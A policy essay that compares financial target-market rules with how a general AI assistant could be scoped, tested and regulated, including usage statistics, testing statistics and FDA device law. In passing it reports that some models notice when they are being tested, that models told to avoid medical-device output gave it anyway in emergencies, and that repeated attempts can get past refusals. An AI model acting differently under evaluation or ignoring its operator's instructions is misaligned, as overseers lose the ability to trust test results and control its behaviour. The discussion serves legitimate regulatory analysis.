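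By 2024 ASIC found no issuer asking customers to certify outright that they were in the target market, but many questionnaires were still easy to pass. Some displayed the required answer next to the question, or made "yes" the right answer to every question. Some issuers telephoned customers to explain a difficult question, after which the customers changed their answers and qualified. One provider asked people to confirm that they had enough money for living expenses even if they had just said they were unemployed.

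A better questionnaire asks about facts the customer knows, such as income, debts and spending, and leaves the firm to review the answers and judge whether she fits the target market. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Australian Unity Funds Management Limited* (Federal Court of Australia, 2025), the firm had issued interests in a fund 89 times without requiring a completed questionnaire. Another 239 times, it had the questionnaire but did not review it.

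An AI developer that asks users to state their purpose would face the same difficulty, and some users, such as thieves, would have a reason to lie. Most of the people in ASIC's examples were only misinformed or in a hurry.

All eight asset managers in the FCA review had trouble getting information about end customers from distributors, even when they asked for it. They were reluctant to insist because the information was commercially sensitive and they depended on the distributors. The worst gaps were in pooled accounts, where a platform holds investments for many customers who buy without advice. ESMA found that a significant number of firms reported to manufacturers only on request.

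In Australia, ASIC examined 12 fund issuers more closely. Some accepted distributors' assurances of compliance without asking for evidence. Committees that had worked on a fund's target market determination before launch were generally inactive afterwards. None of the 12 had a plan for withdrawing a fund if a review went badly. Similarly, the FCA had found that most of the asset managers it reviewed kept poor records and could not always recall which checks they had made.

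The American Express case suggests that collecting data is not enough. The company had monthly figures, reports and a working group, but it lacked a threshold that would force a decision and a person who knew that the decision was theirs to make. A developer running its own AI app can see far more of what its customers do than a fund manager can, but it would need both too.

### Did the rules change anything?

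The PPI and minibond cases don't show whether rules on product design work. They explain why regulators wanted such rules, but they would look the same whether or not the rules later worked. A fair test would compare sales to unsuitable customers, or those customers' losses, before and after the rules took effect, or between similar products inside and outside the rules. The regulators' reviews mostly examined firms' documents and sales practices instead.

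The clearest evidence of an effect is in the target market determinations themselves. After ASIC's first stop orders, 12 issuers amended 18 determinations and five issuers withdrew seven. Some of the changes were substantive. One issuer had suggested that people could put up to 75% of their investable assets into a single high-risk product, and it cut the figure to 25%. Another proposed cutting its limit from 25% to 5%, then withdrew the product. ASIC would have found it much harder to get these changes quickly without published determinations to object to.

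In 2024 ASIC also saw less mass marketing of high-risk products, better board oversight and limits on how often a customer could retake a questionnaire. One issuer that had allowed unlimited attempts agreed to allow one every 60 days. By then ASIC had issued 88 interim stop orders. However, the 2024 review covered a different mix of firms and products, including funeral insurance and consumer credit, so its findings can't be compared cleanly with those from 2023.

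The American Express case is more interesting than its penalty suggests, because the new duty to review probably contributed to the withdrawal of its two cards. The older card had been on sale since 2008, and more than half of applications were failing in 2020. Both cards came off the market nine months after the Australian obligations began, which was six weeks later than the law required.

There is little evidence about how customers fared, partly because firms do not collect it. Most of the issuers in ASIC's 2024 review did little or nothing to test how products had turned out for buyers. A few did better, including a derivatives provider that planned to review its target market if the share of customers' accounts losing money rose by 10% in a year. Another compared what customers had said about their trading plans with what they later did, and followed up when the two differed.

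In 2024 and 2025, ESMA ran another large exercise covering 245 firms in 29 countries' supervisory systems. iason's *ESMA Promotes Proportionate Supervision of MiFID II Sustainability Requirements* (2026) explains that the exercise examined how firms handle sustainability in suitability checks and product governance. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the weaknesses of 2021 have gone away.

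The rules seem to have improved how firms describe and sell products, at least where a regulator checked. It is still mostly a guess whether fewer people end up with the wrong product, although removing the worst determinations probably had some effect.

### Who gets turned away?

Every exclusion has a drawback, and critics of target markets argue that regulators underestimate it. For example, a Firstmac depositor with A$20,000 in a term deposit and A$400,000 elsewhere might reasonably want to move the A$20,000 into High Livez for a higher return. A cautious firm could decide that writing to any depositor is too risky, and she would never hear about the fund. If the firm also decides that advising her costs too much, she loses the advice too.

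ESMA's stakeholder group feared much the same. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, which represents German banks, told ESMA that documenting every choice about a target market would significantly increase record keeping. A firm can avoid some of this work by offering fewer products. Some Australian issuers told ASIC that they had stopped using outside distributors to supervise sales better, which probably gives customers fewer places to buy the issuers' products.

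One reply to the objection is that Australian law does not require every buyer to belong to the target market. The depositor with A$420,000 can still buy the fund, and Firstmac could have written to people like her if it had first found out who they were. Its later screening questions took a few minutes by phone.

Firms can also respond by designing a different product. One issuer in ASIC's 2024 review tracked its questionnaire results, found that many applicants fell outside the target market for its high-risk product, and was considering a lower-risk product for them. This is how product governance should work, though one firm's plan isn't much evidence.

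ESMA's reply that supervisors saw no such narrowing in 2021 is some evidence against it, but those supervisors were checking whether firms followed the rules, not looking for people who had gone without suitable products. Complaint statistics can include customers who bought the wrong fund, but they miss people who never heard about a suitable one, because those people don't know they have anything to complain about.

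A regulator would have to track what rejected applicants did with their money to settle the matter. Until then, the strength of the objection depends largely on what else applicants can buy. An investor who cannot buy High Livez can choose from many other funds, so a mistaken refusal does her little harm. It would do much more harm if the product had no close substitute.

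## Trying to write a target market for a general-purpose model

Suppose the developer of a general chat assistant had to publish an Australian target market determination before launch. No law requires this of an AI company, but the Australian form is useful to try because it leaves less room for vagueness than the EU's rules. ASIC's *Product design and distribution obligations* (2020), the regulator's guide to the law, lists the parts of a determination, including the target market, sales conditions, review triggers, review dates and the information that distributors must report back.

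The determination below is for an imaginary assistant that costs €20 a month, and all the numbers are invented. The first five rows follow ESMA's categories for describing investors.

| Field | Entry for the chat assistant |
|---|---|
| Type of customer | Adults, and organisations of any size |
| Knowledge and experience | Can write a message in a supported language; understands that answers may be wrong |
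| Ability to bear loss | Can afford €20 a month; can cope with the consequences of a wrong answer |
| Risk tolerance | Depends on the question |
| Objectives and needs | Wants help with writing, facts, advice, plans, code, pictures or conversation |
| Excluded groups | Children under 13; people in immediate danger; anyone planning to hurt or rob somebody |
| Sales conditions | Users need an account; they must prove their identity before the assistant will search software for security flaws; companies building on the model must describe their service |
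| Review triggers | A new ability, such as making video; one type of use doubling its share of messages within a month; more than 1 in 1,000 sampled answers about medication dangerously wrong |
| Review dates | Four weeks after launch, then every three months |

To judge an entry, imagine deleting it. Would a tester, a seller or a user then do anything differently?

The entry for type of customer hardly defines a target market, since it covers every adult and every organisation. It leaves out only children, some of whom appear again under excluded groups. The needs entry is also too broad, listing most things people do with words and pictures. ASIC has stopped sales of investment products with much narrower target markets.

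The knowledge entry is less strict than it looks. A buyer of the leveraged note had to understand that it doubled her losses, and a broker could check this with a question or two. Knowing that an assistant's answers may be wrong doesn't help a user much, because she also needs to know which ones are wrong. A pharmacist will notice a bad answer about ibuprofen but may miss a bad one about her lease. Nobody has enough knowledge and experience for everything the assistant can discuss.

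### The same person on a different day

The entries on loss and risk are meaningful only for one question at a time. An investor's savings and attitude to risk usually change slowly, so a broker can ask about them once and rely on the answers for a while. But a user of the assistant might ask for a better slide title at ten in the morning, when a wrong answer would do little harm. At three the next morning, with the same income, education and account, she asks how much paracetamol to give her son for a fever, and a wrong answer could harm him.

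The possible loss also has no upper limit. The buyer of the €1,000 note could never lose more than €1,000, so the bank could ask whether she could afford to lose that much. The assistant's user might lose far more than the €20 subscription.

A developer can still name some people whom the assistant would harm, or who would use it to harm others, even if it can't describe everyone it would help. But of the exclusions in the table, age is the only one the developer can try to check when a person signs up. Signs that a user is in danger or planning a crime appear during a conversation, if at all. An ordinary user can also enter and leave an excluded group within hours.

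Financial regulators have faced a mild version of this problem. Bright Law's *ASIC Regulatory Guide on product design and distribution obligations* notes that ASIC does not define vulnerability but lists factors that can contribute to it. An issuer can work with such a list because a customer buys a fund once and holds it for years, whereas the assistant's user makes a new decision with every message.

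The conditions and triggers work best. A compliance officer could act on every one of them, and the triggers include numbers, which American Express's triggers do not. But how much the conditions achieve depends on how the model reaches the user. The developer can enforce them in its own app, must trust or check that a company building on the model follows them, and cannot enforce them on anyone who has downloaded the weights.

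### Would the determination pass?

ASIC says an issuer cannot offer a product if it cannot identify an appropriate target market. ASIC's *Attachment to RG 274* (2024) makes clear that the test is objective, so a persuasive explanation in the issuer's document would not be enough.

The assistant might still pass, because the law requires only that the results be likely. Nearly every adult belongs to the target market, so buyers are almost certain to be in it. The assistant would probably also suit most people who use it for emails and recipes. If it suited 97% of its users, that would seem to satisfy any normal reading of "likely", but if it had a billion users, the other 3% would be 30 million people.

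A test of what is likely works tolerably for a fund because the target market already excludes many of the people the fund would hurt, and those who remain can lose only what they invested. When a model's market is everyone, the same test becomes a judgement about the average user, who is not the main concern.

### Measured use

The developer guessed the needs in the table. For assistants already on the market, there are measurements.

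The largest study is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts the study's sample at 1.58 million messages, drawn at random from more than 1.1 million conversations, but OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts it at 1.5 million conversations. The study covers only consumer accounts. Automated classifiers sorted the messages into 24 topics, which the researchers grouped into broader categories. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%.

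Some widely discussed uses of ChatGPT account for only a small share of the total. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts programming at 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%, and games and role-play at 0.4%.

The developer could use these figures to replace its list of needs with percentages. The entry would still exclude nobody, but testers would know which uses account for most of the messages, and the trigger that applies when any use doubles would have a baseline.

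The uses of a general-purpose model vary with the time of day, week and year. Anthropic (2026) continuously samples conversations for the Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use its Claude models. In the June edition, personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer that tested its assistant against a sample from one week in May would have seen very few conversations about tax.

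Individual users also change how they use a model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of adults who had opened accounts since October 2025. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task, out of 53 that a classifier could recognise. The 2025 working paper similarly found that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes among existing users. Even if everyone truthfully told a developer their purpose at sign-up, their answers would soon be incomplete.

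New abilities also change what people use a model for. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia use has since risen to 7.8% of messages. For anyone approving a model before release, logs from older models are therefore least useful for predicting how people will use its new abilities.

### Counting messages or counting people

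A small share of messages can involve a large share of users. According to EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*, just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health, but about a quarter of its 800 million weekly users at the time asked about health in a given week. A developer that ranked uses by messages would therefore put health well below writing, even though it would look much more important in a ranking by users.

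Companionship shows a similar gap, although the figures come from different populations and services. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a study published that November, in which Gallup and a research lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Elon University (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had social interactions with chatbots. Someone who read only the message logs, where relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, could easily have treated companionship as a fringe use.

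Surveys can also suggest whom to exclude, but they rarely settle the question. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant made them lonelier or whether they were already lonely and it gave them some company. In the first case, the developer would have a reason to put lonely teenagers in the negative target market. In the second, excluding them would take that company away.

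Such an exclusion could also be very large. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* covers a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four countries, in which about 28% met the threshold for a suspected anxiety disorder. Of all respondents, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal problems with a chatbot, while 37% found it easy with a psychologist. Excluding anxious people would remove more than a quarter of this age group, and some of them would probably not talk to a psychologist instead.

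The effect of a refusal also depends on where and when people ask. Willison (2026) quotes Chengpeng Mou, OpenAI's head of business finance, as saying that in anonymised American data, seven in ten health messages came outside clinic hours and about 600,000 a week came from people who lived at least half an hour's drive from a hospital. These people lose much more from a refusal than an investor did when turned away from High Livez.

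### The gaps in the data

The best data exclude some of the people an approver would most want to know about. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent, and OpenAI accepts that the dataset probably understates business and technical use. The study of new accounts excluded users under 18. None of these logs can include what people do with models they run on their own computers.

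Software assigned the labels because researchers did not read the raw messages, according to OpenAI's *Data dictionary*. This protects users' privacy and is probably accurate enough for counting requests for recipes. It is less reliable for rare and dangerous uses, because users may disguise their purpose and even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. If 1 message in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about 99% of the flagged messages will be harmless.

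One company's figures may not describe how people use another's product either. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of the outputs in Anthropic's chat and office products, even excluding its separate coding tool, while programming made up 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study. The two companies count differently, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large probably reflects different users.

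The main limitation is that nobody can log the use of a product before people use it. A developer replacing one model with a slightly better one in the same app can use the old model's logs, which should be a good guide to everyday requests. A developer with its first product has only surveys, a trial group and other companies' figures. A financial firm defines its target market before launch and then checks that definition against sales data, whereas an AI developer would be writing its description of the market from the sales data.

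### What a clean test result can establish

Usage data help with only half of the problem. The developer also has to know how often each use goes wrong.

Let u be a use, such as asking about medication. Let p(u) be its share of all messages, and h(u) the chance that a message of that kind leads to harm. The chance that a randomly chosen message leads to harm is then

R = Σ p(u)h(u)

where Σ means adding up the products for all uses. Here is an example with only three uses and invented numbers:

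| Use | Share p(u) | Chance of harm h(u) | p(u)h(u), per 10 million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing and facts | 94.999% | 1 in 10 million | 0.95 |
| Health questions | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| Finding software flaws in order to steal | 0.001% | 1 in 10 | 10 |

R is about 16 in 10 million. The rarest use, which accounts for 1 message in 100,000, causes more than half of the harm. The formula treats all harms as equal. An approver who considers the theft of a hospital's records worse than a stomach ache would multiply each term by its severity, and rare uses could then make up an even larger share of the total.

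A financial target market simplifies this sum. If distributors follow it, p(u) is close to zero for uses the product does not fit, and the manufacturer can focus on measuring h(u) for a few others. The developer of a general assistant has to consider the whole sum.

It could try to measure R directly. Suppose testers give the new model 10,000 messages drawn at random from real use and find no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^10,000, which is about 5% when r = 0.0003. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3.

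ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University. At that volume, even a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean more than 750,000 failures every day.

The real volume is probably higher now. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026) still gives 2.5 billion messages a day as OpenAI's latest disclosed figure, but weekly users have grown from about 700 million to more than a billion. If messages grew at the same rate, there would be about 3.6 billion a day, and the test would allow nearly 1.1 million failures.

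These are upper bounds. The model may really fail ten times a day, or never. The trouble is that an approver looking at 10,000 clean results cannot distinguish that model from one that fails hundreds of thousands of times. A bigger test helps, but slowly:

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at 2.5 billion messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 750,000 |
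| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 7,500 |
| 7.5 million | 4 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 7.5 billion | 4 in 10 billion | 1 |

The last row needs as many tests as the app receives messages in three days. Software can generate and mark a million answers fairly cheaply, but being sure that the marking is right is much harder.

A random sample of messages can also miss rare uses. A use that accounts for 1 in 100,000 messages has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000 (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). At 2.5 billion messages a day, people would still send 25,000 messages of that kind daily. The model could cause harm in every one of those cases, and the test would probably not include an example. Testers would need about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

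### What the calculation assumes

All of this is generous to the test. Several assumptions have to hold, and each one can fail in practice:

- The test messages come from the same mix as future use. Before release the developer has at best an older product's mix, and it can change with a weekend, a tax deadline or a new image tool.
- The tests are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question about ibuprofen are closer to one test than to 10,000. Harm may also build up over a conversation lasting weeks, which a single message cannot reveal.
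- The testers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 1.5 million failures a day.
- The model behaves in the test as it will afterwards. The developer may later add tools or change its instructions, and some models notice that somebody is testing them.

Malicious users can also keep retrying. If the model refuses to help a thief 999 times out of 1,000, and each attempt is independent, a thief who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one useful answer. An office worker who gets a bad email draft can simply ask for another, so a failure rate that would be excellent for drafting emails may be too high to stop a thief.

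### Testing dangerous uses on purpose

Testers can improve on random sampling by targeting specific uses. For the use that appears once in 100,000 messages, they can write 10,000 messages and test the model on them. If none leads to harm, they can say with 95% confidence that h(u) is below 3 in 10,000. At most about seven or eight of the 25,000 such messages a day would then lead to harm. The random test could have found no harm even if all 25,000 were harmful, and the targeted test costs roughly the same.

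A sensible developer would do this for every use it considers dangerous, multiply each bound by the use's measured share, and add up the results. With 20 uses, at least one of the bounds will probably be wrong if each is only 95% certain. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the testers need a bound of about 6/n for each use instead of 3/n, so getting the same result takes only twice as many tests.

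Experts can also look for failures by trying odd phrasings or splitting a forbidden request into innocent parts. Finding one failure is often enough for an approver to refuse the model or demand changes. But if the experts find nothing, they can't apply the 3/n rule, because their attempts are not a random sample of what users would try. Their report is evidence about how hard the model is to misuse, and its value depends heavily on who the experts were and how long they had to search.

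For the approver, targeted testing partly replaces a target market because it specifies what to test for. But it works only for uses that somebody has thought of. In a March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on its chat service in February 2026, down from 24% the previous November. The rest was spread across a long tail of less common tasks, which seems to be growing.

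Random sampling remains useful for this tail. Testers can measure what share of sampled messages fit none of the uses on their list. If that share is 2%, then 50 million messages a day belong to uses that nobody has deliberately tested. The share doesn't show whether those uses are dangerous, but it would be worth publishing and using as a trigger for review.

### Splitting the model into narrower products

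A developer could avoid some of these problems by selling several products with narrower markets, all built on the same model. The options broker did something similar when it used separate tests for buying and selling.

The determination for a health version could say that it is for adults with questions about their own symptoms or medicines, or those of somebody they care for, and that it excludes emergencies. As a condition, the assistant would have to ask about age, pregnancy and other medicines before discussing a dose. Doctors and pharmacists could write realistic questions and mark the answers, so testers could estimate h(u) properly. A regulator could set a maximum error rate and refuse approval above it. A narrowly defined market could still be large. On EMARKETER's figures, about 200 million people a week might have a use for such a product.

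For a children's version, the developer can fill in the customer field, provided it can check ages. But the needs field stays nearly as empty as before, because a 12-year-old may ask about fractions, football, a rash or a friend who has stopped eating. The developer can choose gentler defaults and test with messages that children would plausibly write, but it still cannot list the uses. It also has less evidence to work from, because OpenAI's study of new accounts left out children, and surveys like Gallup's count people but collect little information about what they typed.

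Age is also an imperfect stand-in for the risk. The Gallup sample covers ages 15 to 22. A lonely user of a companion is just as lonely on the day she turns 18 and would move to the general version.

The strongest argument for splitting a model into separate products is that an approver could refuse one without refusing the rest. A regulator could keep the health version off the market until it improved, while office workers went on using another version for their emails. If the model is a single product, the approver has to weigh its usefulness for those emails against the harm of wrong advice about paracetamol.

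That argument depends entirely on what the general version does with health questions. If it still answers them, many people will keep using it for that. At 5% of 2.5 billion messages, health questions come to 125 million a day. If half of them moved to the new product, the general version would still receive more than 60 million. The people who stayed would include those who had never heard of the other version and those in too much of a hurry to compare products, such as the mother with the feverish child at three in the morning.

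The general version could refuse all health questions instead. This would separate the two versions in practice, but crudely. A novelist could not get help with a hospital scene, and an employee could not ask for a tactful email about his back operation. People far from a hospital would be unable to get an answer at times when they may have nowhere else to ask, at least if the health version was unapproved or cost extra.

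Or the developer could use software to recognise health questions and pass them to the health version automatically. This seems the most promising arrangement, because it responds to each question as it is asked and doesn't depend on who the user is or whether she chose the right product. The software would also need testing. If it missed 2% of health questions, 2.5 million a day would reach a product that nobody had approved for them. Some would be hard to recognise, because a question about alcohol at a party may be a health question only because the user mentioned her tablets twenty messages earlier.

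Splitting the model into narrow products does very little to stop a thief, who can still use the general version or get access to the underlying model through a company that builds on it. The general version also keeps the uncommon uses, including those nobody has named yet. The more health, homework and legal questions the developer moves into separate products, the harder it is to describe what is left.

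A regulator would need to approve the general assistant's boundaries together with the narrow products. Otherwise, a developer whose health version failed its tests could withdraw it and let the general assistant answer the same questions.

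## How medicine, chemical and vehicle rules treat uses the maker did not state

Manufacturers in other industries also don't know everything people do with their products. A doctor may prescribe an epilepsy drug for back pain, or a workshop may use a metal degreaser to strip paint. The rules for such products let the maker state certain uses and make someone else responsible for the rest. For medicines this is usually the doctor, for chemicals the business that uses them, and for vehicle parts the carmaker. AI regulators could adopt any of these arrangements if there is a comparable intermediary between the model and the people it might harm.

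### Medicines and the doctor's discretion

In the United States, a drug company tests a medicine for a particular condition, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it with a label that describes that use. A doctor may then prescribe it off-label, that is, for another condition, at another dose or for a type of patient the label doesn't cover. The company generally may not promote an unapproved use. To do so, it has to run trials and apply again.

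Off-label prescribing is common, and much of it has little evidence behind it. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a 2001 survey of American doctors to estimate that 21% of prescriptions for 160 drugs were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, the off-label share was 83%.

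Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, tracked adverse drug events in about 46,000 people in Quebec whose family doctors had to record the reason for every prescription. About 12% of prescriptions were off-label, and roughly four fifths of these lacked strong evidence. After adjusting for differences between patients, adverse events were 44% more frequent with off-label use than with approved use, but the rates were about the same when strong evidence supported the off-label use.

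Off-label patients may have been sicker in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the result suggests that off-label use is much less dangerous when evidence supports it. The researchers could see this difference only because the doctors had recorded what each drug was for.

An AI developer under the same rules would have to pick at least one use, prove that the model works for it and avoid advertising the others. Suppose it chose writing, which made up 28% of messages in the ChatGPT study. The other 72% would be off-label, compared with 21% of prescriptions in the American survey.

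The bigger problem is that no doctor is involved when someone asks a chat app about medication. Off-label prescribing is tolerable because a trained person who knows the patient makes the decision and can lose her licence over it. A mother who asks the app about paracetamol makes the decision herself. An off-label drug also comes with some evidence, since the company has already studied its side effects in people. But proof that a model writes good emails is very little evidence of how well it answers questions about medication.

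### When a product becomes a medical device

The maker's intention matters even more for medical devices, because it determines whether the FDA has any authority over the product. US law defines a device partly as something intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A general chatbot is therefore not a device if its developer doesn't intend any of these uses, however often people ask it about their symptoms.

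But the developer does not get to decide this alone. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA's rule on intended uses, the agency looks for "objective intent" in roughly three places:

- what the firm and its representatives say, in labels, advertisements or conversation
- how they designed the product and what it contains
- how they distribute it, including whether they know that people use it for something they don't advertise

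The FDA defended this approach in the Federal Register (2021), arguing that if only advertising counted, firms could escape regulation by leaving out a claim or making a false one. It cited sellers of imitation cocaine who had labelled it as incense and "not for drug use", and another defendant who had sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, where no label was necessary.

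The rule has an exception for off-label use. It does not treat a firm as intending a new use solely because the firm knows that healthcare providers use its device that way. An earlier version seemed to make a manufacturer responsible for any off-label use it knew about, and FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* dates the effort to remove that wording to 2015. The exception covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket review, so a chatbot that is neither can't rely on it.

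Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, apply this reasoning to ChatGPT Health in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). OpenAI launched the product in January 2026 to explain test results and help people prepare for appointments, using health records they upload. OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile argue that it is a medical device anyway, because OpenAI knows people will seek diagnoses and has not designed the product to stop them.

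The point about knowledge is strong, because OpenAI's own figures show how many people ask ChatGPT about health. The argument's weakness is that it applies almost as well to the ordinary version of ChatGPT, and could make a general assistant a medical device because about 5% of its messages concern health. The FDA would not have to review the other 95% in the same way, since for software with several functions it can examine the medical one and assess how the others affect it. It would then face the same problem of drawing boundaries that arises when a developer splits a model into narrower products.

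### Can instructions keep a model within its stated use?

A developer might avoid medical device regulation by telling the model not to act as a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, explained which answers would make it a device, and instructed it not to give them. These were mainly specific instructions about diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

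They then asked both models about patients in five medical settings, first about preventive care and then about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They ran every scenario five times. On preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the instructions. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's answers and 13 of Llama-3's 25 were the kind that would make the software a device. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates.

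The test was small and used models from 2024, and it isn't obvious that the models did anything wrong. Some of the advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Other advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was fit only for clinicians. Weissman and colleagues judged all of it clinically appropriate, although their table of examples includes Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose, which is hard to understand.

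The stated use did not limit the actual use, which is the important result for an approver. If the FDA authorised a model for preventive care, people would also ask it about emergencies and get answers, which Weissman and colleagues compare to off-label use. They suggest looking for better ways to confine a model to its approved purpose. Alternatively, the FDA could authorise "generalized" decision support, or approve the firm instead of each product. They accept that nobody yet knows how best to test a model with such a broad purpose.

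### The disappearing disclaimer

Developers also tell users the intended use directly, by warning that a chatbot is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often these warnings appear. In early 2025 the researchers put 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They looked for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". A suggestion to see a doctor did not count on its own.

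| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The first row comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. The 2024 average also combines very different rates, with Gemini 1.5 Flash giving a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But the last row is fairly convincing, because two of the four models from 2025 never gave a disclaimer and the other two did so in about 2% of answers.

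Sharma and colleagues also tested medical images and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure doesn't fit their other results, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four models would be about 10%, which is still a fall but a much smaller one.

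The researchers tested the models through their APIs, so they would have missed any warning that an app displayed beside the answer. They also could not tell why the disclaimers had disappeared. In the image tests, models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so developers may have decided that better models needed fewer warnings, or users may have found the warnings annoying.

Losing the disclaimers may not matter much. Even the 2022 model used them unevenly, including them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can lead to poisoning. The Australian cases also showed that disclosure does little to stop unsuitable customers. Users would probably soon stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

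But the decline weakens the developer's account of its intended use. If a company tells the regulator that its product is not for medical advice, and the product gives such advice without a disclaimer, the company is relying on a statement that few users will read.

### The FDA in 2026

The FDA has so far mostly left general chatbots alone. In January 2026 it relaxed two guidance documents on digital health. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* (2026) explains that makers of low-risk wellness products can make claims about things such as sleep or stress, but not about diagnosing or managing a disease. The FDA also said it would not enforce device requirements against certain tools that give a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor reviews the recommendation.

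Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said that companies whose software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA*. This is difficult to reconcile with the rule on intended uses, because a statement such as "You probably have shingles" is both information and a diagnosis.

In August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper changes no policy. The main question for a general assistant is whether it counts as a device at all, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't address which software does.

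For software that is a device, the paper grades risk by how far the software goes, from offering information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. The FDA is also considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the maker would first test the software's clinical knowledge and safety behaviour on standard datasets, then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for example with actors playing patients or by running the software alongside real care without acting on its output.

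Medical licensing is an attractive precedent for general-purpose models because a licence also covers more situations than anyone could list. Examiners do not test a new doctor on every combination of illnesses, but they can infer a lot from a sample because people who are good at one task tend to be good at related ones. The new doctor then works under supervision for years. Nobody knows how far the same inference holds for a model. Lenz also objects that the paper does not explain how a maker should set the standard its software must meet, which should happen before the maker chooses the tests.

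A narrow AI product can already get regulatory clearance. In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical device software with a language model that talks to patients. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), clinicians use the platform to deploy AI agents for certain care-related tasks. The product has a defined purpose, a known customer and a clinician in charge, all of which a general assistant lacks.

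Even clinicians who use the tools may not want the responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make the tools' makers responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That seems fair, since a doctor who prescribes off-label can read trials of the drug but has no practical way to find out why a model gave a certain answer. The FDA has more than 500 comments on its paper to consider, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

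In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, the European researchers Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that chatbots that behave like therapists should be treated as medical devices. The regulator would then judge the product by its behaviour, which is harder for the maker to disclaim than a purpose. But the regulator can only see that behaviour by testing the product or waiting for people to use it.

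### Financial questions

General assistants also answer questions about money, and UK law draws a similar line there. Financial regulation does not usually cover explaining what an index fund is. Advising somebody on the merits of buying a particular fund is a regulated activity, and a firm that does it as a business needs authorisation from the FCA. The firm must then check that its advice suits the customer, and a customer who gets bad advice can usually complain to an ombudsman.

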